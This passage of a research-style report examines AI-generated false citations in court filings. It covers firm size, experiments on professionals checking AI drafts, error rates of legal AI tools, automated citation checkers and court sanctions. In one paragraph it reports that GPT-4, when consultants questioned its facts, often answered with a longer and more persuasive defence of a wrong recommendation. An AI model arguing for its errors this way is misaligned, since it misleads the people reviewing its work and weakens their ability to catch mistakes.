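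Ideally *b* would cover only briefs that lawyers wrote with AI. Smart Legal AI (2026), a blog, cites a Clio survey in which 71% of solo practitioners and 93% of mid-sized firms had adopted AI. If the adopters in both groups used AI for the same share of their briefs, counting only those briefs would raise the solo lawyers' relative rate by about 30%.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases. This figure comes from dividing the roughly 40 million cases since January 2023 by the 955 or so hallucination cases that Charlotin had recorded at the time of the report. Clio acknowledges that the count misses undetected errors and that the 40 million include cases where nobody used AI. The figure also combines firms of every size with people who had no lawyer.

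A better base rate exists for people without lawyers, who account for 59% of the American entries. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that their share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, was only 16.8% in 2025. The comparison is rough because most American cases are in state courts, but the gap is large. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), puts 64% of its 100 entries in the self-represented group and 18% in the group for lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not establish which group makes more errors.

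### Who notices the errors

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that when the filer does not check a citation, the job is left to the opponent, the judge and the judge's clerks. Some of these readers have much more time than others. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false AI citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges themselves found at least three apparently fictitious cases and asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had raised them.

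A small firm suing a large company often faces a large law firm with enough staff to look up every citation. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a similar case in which Arnold & Porter, a large firm, won a ruling for more than $66,000 against a self-represented opponent. A large firm's opponent may have fewer people to check citations, though in the biggest disputes both sides are well staffed. Boies Schiller Flexner, which found Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, is not a small firm.

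A brief enters the database only if it contains an error and that error leads to a decision Charlotin finds. Small firms could therefore appear 2.5 times as often per brief as larger firms while making errors at the same rate, if their errors were 2.5 times as likely to lead to such a decision.

Large firms may also correct their errors quietly, before or after filing. If an associate deletes a false citation before filing, the firm's checks have worked and the case should not be in the count. If the firm finds the error after filing and sends the court a corrected brief, the judge may never mention AI, and the database will omit an unchecked draft that reached a court. Large firms probably have more staff for both kinds of correction, so a low count could mean that they check drafts well or that they correct errors well after filing.

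Misstatements of real cases are also harder to spot than fictitious cases. If large firms use tools that remove the fictitious cases but leave the misstatements, a smaller share of their remaining errors will be discovered.

Better detection may also explain some of the database's growth from 149 cases to 690 in about six months of 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) expresses doubt that better detection was the reason, because it should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a judge who became suspicious of AI in 2025 would have checked new briefs and had little reason to reopen old ones.

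A random sample of briefs would avoid most of these problems. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes an archive of federal filings and a free service that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. Researchers could draw briefs from firms of each size and check every citation, whether or not an opponent had complained. They would need briefs from before 2022 for comparison, because Liu and colleagues' citation-checking system also found errors in briefs written before lawyers had these AI models. The study would still miss most misstatements of real cases, and state court filings are harder to collect.

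Consulting has no equivalent of the database or the archive, and a client who finds a false reference in a private report can settle the matter with the firm without telling anyone. The court counts also leave out contracts and advice, which make up much of the work of large law firms. The counts therefore cannot show whether consulting firms, or law firms outside court, check AI drafts more or less than litigators do.

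### Other differences between small and large firms

Even a reliable difference in rates would not show that firm size was the cause, because small firms tend to have poorer clients and many cases have budgets too small for much checking. Lee and Willging (2009), in *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, asked lawyers about recently closed federal civil cases. The median cost to plaintiffs, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000, while 5% of plaintiffs spent $280,000 or more. The ten-hour check in the earlier invented example cost the firm $3,000, which is a fifth of the median and about 1% of $280,000.

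Practice area is another possible cause. Of the 587 American lawyer cases, Vaquill AI counts 135 contract disputes, the largest group, followed by 76 tort, 68 civil rights and 61 employment cases. Individuals bring many of the cases in the last three groups, often through small firms. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file in each area, so the base-rate problem applies here too.

Access to paid legal databases probably explains less. Hicks notes that tools that flag overturned decisions generally require a subscription, so a poorer firm is more likely to miss one. But anyone can check for free whether a case exists. Paid tools do not prevent the problem either. Of the 117 American lawyer cases in which Vaquill AI found a tool named, roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 involved ChatGPT or one of its models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a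 court filing whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

How lawyers charge may matter more than firm size. Pfefferkorn attributed 64 of the 114 cases to the plaintiff's side, 35 to the defendant's and 15 to neither. This comparison has a better base rate than the one by firm size, because an ordinary lawsuit has both a plaintiff and a defendant, and both file briefs. In a 2009 survey by the ABA Section of Litigation, 98% of defence lawyers billed by the hour, while 74% of plaintiffs' lawyers worked for a contingent (success) fee.

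The invented example suggested that a success fee gives a firm a strong reason to check, because an error reduces its own income, so plaintiffs' lawyers should have done better than they did. One explanation is that contingent fees may make them less careful, because they have to fund every hour of checking until the case pays, if it ever does, and may have other cases waiting. Another is that their errors may be more likely to be caught, because defence lawyers can bill for looking up the plaintiff's citations, while plaintiffs' lawyers usually earn nothing extra for checking the defence's. Pfefferkorn's published figures count side and firm size separately, so they cannot show whether solo defence lawyers paid by the hour have fewer errors than solo plaintiffs' lawyers paid a share of the damages.

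## Experiments on professionals who draft and check with AI

Researchers can measure how AI affects professionals' work by giving people the same task, deciding at random who uses AI, and grading every answer. Court records don't allow this comparison because they can't show how the same lawyer would have worked without AI. Researchers have run such experiments with consultants, recruiters and law students, mostly to measure speed and quality. Very few experiments have varied pay, deadlines or review, the conditions that a firm's business model determines.

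### Consultants at BCG

The best-known experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). According to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 758 consultants each worked either without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but how the consultants treated a convincing wrong answer is still of interest.

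About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 tasks, which ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had tested the tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 did them well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders scored about 32% higher.

The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands could grow most. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material. A spreadsheet seemed to have everything needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

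| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Subjective score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI were wrong more often, yet their recommendations scored higher for coherence. A partner who reads a draft mainly to check that it is coherent would have had less reason to question the AI-assisted ones. The group with the prompt guide did worst, but the gap between the two AI groups is small and could be due to chance. Because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail, the drop in accuracy does not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work.

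The consultants had a career reason to be careful. Everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5%, received credit towards their annual bonus, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. These rewards were the same for all three groups, so the experiment cannot show whether larger ones would have helped. No manager reviewed the recommendations before the graders saw them, although a manager normally would at a consulting firm.

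Randazzo and colleagues (2025) found in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* that when consultants checked GPT-4's facts or pushed back, it often responded with a longer and more persuasive defence of its recommendation. A reviewer who asks the AI that wrote a draft whether the draft is right can therefore become more confident in an error.

Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, interviewed 78 of the junior consultants soon after the experiment. These juniors had little experience with generative AI, though partners might expect juniors to know more about a new technology. They mostly suggested reducing its risks by changing how people worked on a project, and seldom suggested changing the AI system or how the firm deployed it. Juniors have since had three more years of practice, so the finding may no longer hold.

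### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. People may check less as AI improves, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 freelance recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

Each recruiter judged 44 job applications, of which the last 32 counted, and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data on people who had taken an international skills test, so each decision had a known right answer. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned them to work without AI or with AI recommendations of different quality, and told those with AI roughly how accurate their system was.

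| AI recommendations | How often recruiters followed them | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

In this experiment, recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% system took 10 seconds longer. These results are less dramatic than the claim people often cite the experiment to prove, that good AI makes people lazy. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book that describes recruiters with the better AI as careless and worse than those with no AI.

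The difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

Collins also notes that the 85% system would have done far better alone than with a recruiter. For every 100 applications, recruiters turned correct recommendations into wrong decisions about 11 more times than they corrected wrong ones. On this reading, they interfered too much. Experienced recruiters gained the most from the weaker system but benefited less than inexperienced ones from perfect advice, probably because they were more willing to overrule it.

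In professional firms, the value of checking an AI draft depends largely on whether the checker gets new information. A recruiter can only guess someone's mathematical ability from a CV, so overruling the AI means replacing one guess with another. A lawyer who opens a cited case finds out whether the citation is right. A partner who skims an AI draft and relies on instinct is closer to the recruiter's position.

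Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the weaker AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, so the wording could have affected them as much as the AI's quality did. He thinks the results for time and effort are more likely to replicate.

### Law students and invented sources

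*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer systems. OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem in steps before answering. Vincent AI, a legal product, uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, meaning that it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. In the experiment, 127 law students each did six assignments, such as a client email, a contract and a legal memo. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

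Both systems improved quality on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). They also reduced the time spent on five of the six by 12% to 37%. Most of the quality improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either system improved accuracy was mixed. As in the BCG experiment, AI improved what a quick reader notices in a draft more reliably than it improved correctness.

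The researchers also counted 11 hallucinations in assignments done with o1-preview, four in those done without AI and three in those done with Vincent AI. If every student finished, there were 254 assignments of each kind, so the o1-preview total is about one hallucination for every 23 assignments. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, advertised the result in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) as fewer hallucinations than humans. That claim rests on a difference of one hallucination, and with totals this small, even the difference between 11 and four could be due to chance.

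These totals count only the errors that remained when the students handed in their work, so a low total could mean that the AI system made few errors or that the students caught many. The students risked no court sanction, and no senior colleague read the work after them.

Two of the same researchers, Schwarcz and Cleveland, ran a follow-up trial with two other colleagues. It involved about 100 students and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. Students had up to 75 minutes to summarize a legal rule from five sources, and only one group could use AI. Everyone then answered questions and wrote a second memo without AI, then spent 20 minutes revising that memo with Gemini.

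Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, and that students who had used it also did better on the second memo. In the revision, weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The researchers suggest avoiding AI when time is artificially short or the lawyer is tired, as is often the case on evenings before a filing.

The revision result is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. All the students revised with AI, so there was no comparison group revising by hand. Memos that score unusually high the first time also tend to score a little lower the second time, however they are revised. Because everyone had the same 20 minutes, the trial did not test whether a longer deadline would have helped.

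### Pay, deadlines and second readers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing how professionals check AI drafts under hourly and fixed fees, or with and without a second reviewer. The closest experiments used simpler tasks.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. The three experiments included over 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People were much more accurate when the assistant was right than when it was wrong, a gap about as large as the difference between 70% and 30% correct. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had led them into errors.

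One of the experiments added time pressure, and another added pay for each item together with feedback, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. A faulty assistant still lowered accuracy under every condition, while an accurate one reduced the harm from time pressure and increased the benefit from pay and feedback. A reviewer at a professional firm would usually get much slower feedback, if any.

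*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested pay more directly, with raters who checked AI output. An earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found that higher rewards reduced over-reliance on AI. In the 2025 study, a bonus for accuracy did not make raters more accurate overall, with or without AI help. It did seem to help with harder items, where the AI system had been wrong, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. But that result was barely statistically significant, and the raters who had both AI help and a bonus worked a week later than those without the bonus.

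Very high pay may lead people to spend longer on a task without making them much more accurate. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 college students in Nairobi no reward, a standard reward or a very large one for avoiding common reasoning errors. The very large reward increased response times by 40% but barely improved the answers. The tasks did not involve AI, and many required an insight that extra effort may not produce. Looking up a citation takes more effort than insight, so pay could have a stronger effect there. But the result gives reason to doubt that reviewers who bill more hours will find more errors when judging whether an argument is sound.

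The lack of experiments with a second reader matters because people may check less when they know someone else will check too. If a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors, two who work independently and just as carefully would catch 84%. But if the first catches only 40% because a colleague will read the draft next, and the second catches 20% of what remains because a colleague has already read it, together they catch 52%, which is less than the one reviewer working alone. The emails in the Lacey case show two firms relying on each other in this way, but one case cannot show how common it is.

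### How often legal AI tools are wrong

How much checking an AI draft needs depends on how often the tool is wrong. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that in a test led by Magesh and Surani (2025), the research tools that Lexis and Westlaw sell to lawyers produced incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that these errors include misdescriptions of real cases as well as invented ones. The test is old enough to have used GPT-4 for comparison, and the Lexis and Westlaw tools have both changed since.

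Liu and colleagues used a narrower measure, which counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases, but not if the model misdescribed a real case. They asked eight ChatGPT models, each of which had been the free default at some point, to write documents like those that had led to trouble in court. The 92 prompts produced over 8,000 citations.

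The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 25 citations would have a 27% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at that GPT-4o release's rate and an 82% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and cited less famous cases, which take longer to look up.

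Nobody seems to have published the same test on the models released since GPT-5.1. The rate fell and then rose again, so a firm cannot safely assume that a newer model makes fewer such errors. Prompts modelled on known failures may produce more errors than ordinary legal work does, and a paid tool connected to a case database may produce fewer.

### Whether software can do the checking

Software can help a person check without replacing them. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of AI help on 206 law students reading legal complaints. When AI highlighted relevant passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved quality, probably because a summary is another AI text that needs checking, while a highlight takes the reader to the original text.

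*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a tool for reviewing default judgments in debt cases, which courts grant when the person sued does not respond. The tool highlights passages and cites its sources. People who used it were faster and more accurate, and according to the paper, this may be the first trial to find both gains on a legal task. The tool was built for one narrow job, which probably made it easier to design a good check.

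Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could find false citations by itself. They took 1,000 excerpts from court briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written descriptions of what courts had decided. Their best checker was a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases and the web over many steps. It found 82.8% of the errors in the test portion, while GPT-5 without search tools found 63.1%.

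The first of those figures is the checker's *recall*, the share of real errors that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors, and for this checker it was 47.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.476 × 0.828 ÷ (0.476 + 0.828) = 60.5%

A checker that flagged every citation would have perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 would be low. For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 checker flagged about 83 and raised 91 false alarms.

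In real briefs, a higher proportion of the checker's flags would probably be false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts were wrong, so 91 false alarms for every 100 errors means the checker flagged very roughly 30% of the correct citations. At that rate, in a brief with 25 citations, one of them false, the checker would raise about seven false alarms and have an 83% chance of flagging the false citation. A lawyer who looked up only the flagged citations would check about eight instead of 25, but would miss the false one about one time in six. After several false alarms, the lawyer might also take the next flag less seriously.

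The checker's recall also varied by type of error. It found most invented cases and mismatched names, 84.0% of misstated content and 82.6% of altered quotations, but only 18.2% of wrong page references. At these rates, it would have caught about seven of the ten faulty citations that the K&L Gates partner listed in the Lacey case. It would probably have missed the two wrong page numbers, which were the least serious of the ten errors.

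A quarter of the missed errors in the categories Liu and colleagues examined arose because the checker reached its limit of 30 steps, which a firm could raise by paying for more computing. Mistakes in checking page references are harder to prevent, because only Westlaw and LexisNexis have the official page numbers for many cases. Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. It lacked 129 of the correct citations in the test, and GPT-5 flagged 24% of those as false, while Qwen3.5, a smaller model, flagged 66%. A checker with access to a paid database should therefore do better even without a better model, although this favours firms that can afford the database.

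The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, and GPT-5 took an average of 17 steps per excerpt. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. They also planted most of the errors themselves, so their test doesn't show whether a model would catch mistakes in its own draft. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies most directly to that case.

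The GPT-5 results cover models from 2025, and newer ones may be much better checkers, but lawyers would still have to trust them. Li, Liu and Guo (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers about verifying facts in work outside court, and found that concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and liability limited their use of AI for this verification. A lawyer who is personally responsible for a false citation may repeat the software's check by hand, in which case the firm saves no time.

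## Sanctions, liability, insurance and client contracts

When an unchecked AI draft does damage, a court may punish the lawyer who signed it, the firm or even the client. If the client sues for negligence, an insurer may pay most of the claim. A firm deciding whether to pay for checking a draft has a financial reason to count only the losses it would bear itself.

### The lawyer who signs and the lawyers who supervise

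In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments rest on existing law, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many corporate disputes, applied a similar rule to a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger who had used AI to revise a brief and blamed a paralegal's review for the false citations that got through. In her July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) called the duty to inquire "nondelegable". A lawyer can still have a paralegal check the citations, but remains responsible for the result.

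Several lawyers often sign the same brief. ComplexDiscovery reports that in September 2026 a judge on the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals took the view that each of them bears some responsibility. Florida's court rules are more explicit. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the state's Supreme Court changed them in May to require verification that the legal authorities in a filing exist and that the citations are accurate.

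Supervisors have separate duties under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. Rule 5.1 requires partners to make reasonable efforts to set up measures that keep the firm's lawyers within the rules. It also requires anyone who directly supervises another lawyer to make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyer complies. Rule 5.3 applies the same duties to work by paralegals, contractors and other non-lawyers.

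A supervisor is responsible for someone else's violation only if they ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. A partner who never asks whether a draft contains AI text may therefore avoid responsibility for a false citation, although a regulator could still discipline the partner for weak supervision. Juniors have less protection because Rule 5.2 lets them rely on a supervisor's decision only if it reasonably settled a debatable question, and whether a cited case exists is not debatable.

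### Charging for AI work and for review

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the Model Rules of Professional Conduct to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies and train their staff, and the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but it is the main national guidance on what American lawyers can charge for when they use AI.

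A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing an AI system can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the system saved. The lawyer usually can't charge for learning to use the system either. A firm should treat AI features built into ordinary office software as overhead, but it can usually pass on to a client what an outside supplier charges for work on that client's matter.

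The memo in the earlier example took ten hours to draft and three to check, so at $600 an hour it cost the client $7,800. If AI cuts the drafting to one hour, the lawyer can bill $2,400, three quarters of it for the check. A lawyer who skips the check can honestly bill only $600. Under hourly billing, Opinion 512 therefore gives firms a reason to check, provided that clients accept the charge.

The opinion's warning that the usual flat fee may become unreasonable is more controversial. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, accepts the limits on hourly billing but finds the limits on alternative fees potentially troubling. Those limits could also discourage checking. If competition or the ethics rules pushed a flat fee for the memo down from $7,800 to $600, the price of an unchecked draft, the firm would lose money on every memo it checked.

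### Firm leaders and auditors

English judges expect more from the people who run firms. The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited decisions that did not exist. In Ayinde, a junior barrister's pleading cited five such decisions. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports that an earlier judge could not establish that AI had produced them, but still ordered the legal team to pay the costs it had wasted and referred it to its regulators. In Al-Haroun, the solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI.

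Edge (2025) says the duty to check applies both to lawyers who use AI themselves and to those who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee. Managing partners and heads of chambers (groups of barristers who share premises and staff) must also take practical and effective measures to make sure everyone understands this duty. The court did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer. But it warned that judges in future cases would ask whether leaders had met these responsibilities, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025).

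A firm's AI policy is weak evidence that its lawyers check AI drafts. Butler Snow, Gordon Rees and Sullivan & Cromwell all had policies when they filed false citations. In a District of Columbia case, the firm told the court that it banned AI drafting and trained its staff every year. ComplexDiscovery notes that the firm did not attach the policy or explain how it was communicated to its lawyers. The firm asked to keep its brief on file with the bad citations blacked out. The judges called this "effectively no sanction at all", struck out the whole brief and referred the matter to the disciplinary authorities.

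Auditors have more detailed guidance on what a check should involve. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* in March 2026. The guidance calls for reviewers who are competent to find errors and know about automation bias. In one example, a hypothetical audit firm uses AI to summarize a company's board minutes but still requires an auditor to read the minutes. The firm considers a more complex system that might make this reading unnecessary, but decides that current models may not be consistent enough and that having someone read the minutes is more efficient.

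The guidance allows less review of a tool that has performed well in tests, especially if the firm controls how staff use it. Large firms gain most from this because they can spread the cost of testing over more audits. If testing costs $200,000 and saves two hours of review per audit at $300 an hour, the firm needs 334 audits to recover the cost, and it may have to test again when the supplier updates the model. However, the Financial Reporting Council's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that firms and the individuals who sign audits remain as accountable as before.

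### How courts divide the blame

Federal Rule 11 and Delaware's version make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. In Leiske, Will therefore demanded sworn statements from both the lawyer and Richards Layton. The lawyer had to explain who entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal received and whether any attorney verified the cited text. The firm had to produce its AI policies and explain how it communicated them.

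She also wanted to know about the lawyer's first attempt to fix the brief, which removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In November 2026 she fined the lawyer $2,500 and decided not to penalize the firm, according to *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (Bureau of AI, 2026). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use, so lack of familiarity with AI does not explain the failure.

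Law360 reports that in another Delaware ruling that autumn, a federal magistrate judge fined two lawyers but not the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute.

Kansas judge Julie Robinson was stricter in Lexos v. Overstock. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to write a motion while under personal stress, and had meant to check the citations but never did. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) reports that five lawyers signed the documents, none verified the cases, and some had not read the motion. *Lawyers fined $12k after using AI-generated evidence as judge blasts ‘incompetence’*, which relays a Reuters report, lists fines of $5,000 for the lawyer who used ChatGPT, $3,000 each for two others and $1,000 for the local counsel.

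Sparing a local counsel who had no time to check seems fair, but it gives local lawyers less reason to insist on seeing a brief earlier. Even a $1,000 fine could change that, because a local lawyer can refuse to sign a brief until they have had time to read it. Lexos also casts some doubt on the idea that success fees encourage checking. The main firm was working for a contingent fee, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026), so losing the case would have cost it money.

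Other courts have imposed financial sanctions on firms as well as their lawyers. A New York appeal court fined a lawyer $8,000 and the firm $2,500 over fake AI citations in a brief in a trip-and-fall case (Mealey's, *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions*, 2026). In Colorado, a federal judge imposed a single $3,000 sanction on a lawyer and her firm and also awarded attorney fees (Mealey's, *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct*, 2025).

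| Case | Individual lawyers | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leiske | $2,500 fine | No penalty |
| New York appeal | $8,000 fine | $2,500 fine |
| Colorado | Shared a $3,000 sanction with the firm | Shared the sanction |
| Lacey | No penalty | $31,100 between two firms |
| Butler Snow | Reprimands and removal from the case | No penalty |
| Gordon Rees | Reprimand | Paid $55,721 of other parties' legal fees |

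Whether a court fines the lawyer or the firm matters because they control different parts of the check. A lawyer decides whether to open a cited case, but the firm sets targets for billable hours and decides how many people review a brief. If a court fines only the lawyer, the firm keeps whatever it saved by understaffing the review. The firm may reimburse the lawyer, in which case it would bear the cost of the fine without any finding against it.

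Clients can be liable too. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes Ader, a New York case in which the judge ordered both the defendants and their lawyers to compensate the other side for the delay caused by false citations. Federal Rule 11 does not let judges fine a client for a lawyer's unfounded legal arguments, but the client can still lose a motion, as Lacey did.

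### Fines and the cost of a check

Many fines are about equal to the cost of one careful check. But a firm pays for every check, while a court fines a lawyer only if somebody discovers an error. Law360's *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* reports a $500 fine for a solo practitioner whose remorse the judge noted. ip fray lists larger fines of $13,000 for two lawyers in California and $24,400 for two in Puerto Rico, whose filings contained at least 55 false or faulty citations.

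In the invented example, the full check costs $3,000. In about 1.1% of drafts, it catches an error that somebody would otherwise discover, so a $2,500 fine adds $27 to the check's value. The first hour, spent looking up citations, costs $300 and avoids $18 in expected fines. The fine would have to be about $41,700 for avoided fines alone to cover the cost of that hour.

The result changes if the brief is very likely to contain an error. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a brief with 25 citations had an 82% chance of at least one hallucinated citation. At that chance and with the same $2,500 fine, the first hour of checking would save $369, which is more than it costs. Even a modest fine can therefore justify a cite-check, but only if the lawyer knows how unreliable the AI system is.

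The indirect costs can be much larger than the fine. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a federal judge who fined a lawyer only $250 but also found the lawyer inadequate to represent the class in a class action. Lawyers in that role are often paid out of the settlement, so losing it can mean losing that payment.

Some courts also make the lawyer who filed the errors pay the opponent who found them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes several such awards and warns that lawyers who don't check an opponent's brief can harm their own client. If these awards doubled the chance of discovery in the invented example to 60%, the smallest loss that would justify the full check would fall from about $278,000 to $139,000.

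Opponents do not find every error, however. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authorities in a motion, while the opponent had flagged one false quotation. Judge Mark Kearney had waited to see whether the opponent would also file false citations. He ordered one of the two lawyers responsible to pay $4,000 to a legal aid organization and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

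### Whether sanctions deter

The growing number of cases is consistent with sanctions working well or not at all. American cases involving lawyers appeared about 2.2 times as fast in 2026 as in 2025, but nobody counts the AI-assisted briefs lawyers file, and judges and opponents have also become more suspicious. If lawyers filed three times as many of these briefs in 2026, the number of cases per brief would have fallen by about a quarter.

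Individual repeat offenders are clearer evidence, though they may be unusual. A Philadelphia lawyer with nearly 40 years of experience paid a $2,500 fine for AI errors and had to take legal education classes. Just over a year later, the same judge fined the lawyer $5,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The lawyer argued that reputational damage and payments in other cases were punishment enough. The judge replied that the repeated misconduct was "a sign that additional deterrence is needed" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

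Larger fines could backfire by giving lawyers more reason to hide errors. Brinsa describes a federal government lawyer who told a court that fabricated quotations came from a draft filed by mistake, but did not disclose the use of AI. Judges can reduce this risk by being much more lenient with lawyers who admit their errors than with those who mislead the court.

The prospect of a fine for unchecked AI text also has little effect on a lawyer who does not know that the text came from AI, as in Lacey. The prospect could still prompt lawyers to check every citation.

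Researchers could use Florida's new rule to measure deterrence. They could check random samples of Florida briefs for errors from before and after the change, and compare them with briefs from states that did not change their rules. Unlike a count of sanctions, this would include errors that nobody had noticed.

### Insurance and negligence

Professional indemnity insurance, which American lawyers usually call malpractice insurance, covers clients' claims for negligent work but generally excludes court fines. The firm pays the first part of each claim, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Most American states do not require lawyers to have this insurance, but English solicitors must have it. Their regulator's minimum terms allow only a short list of exclusions, which did not include AI in 2025.

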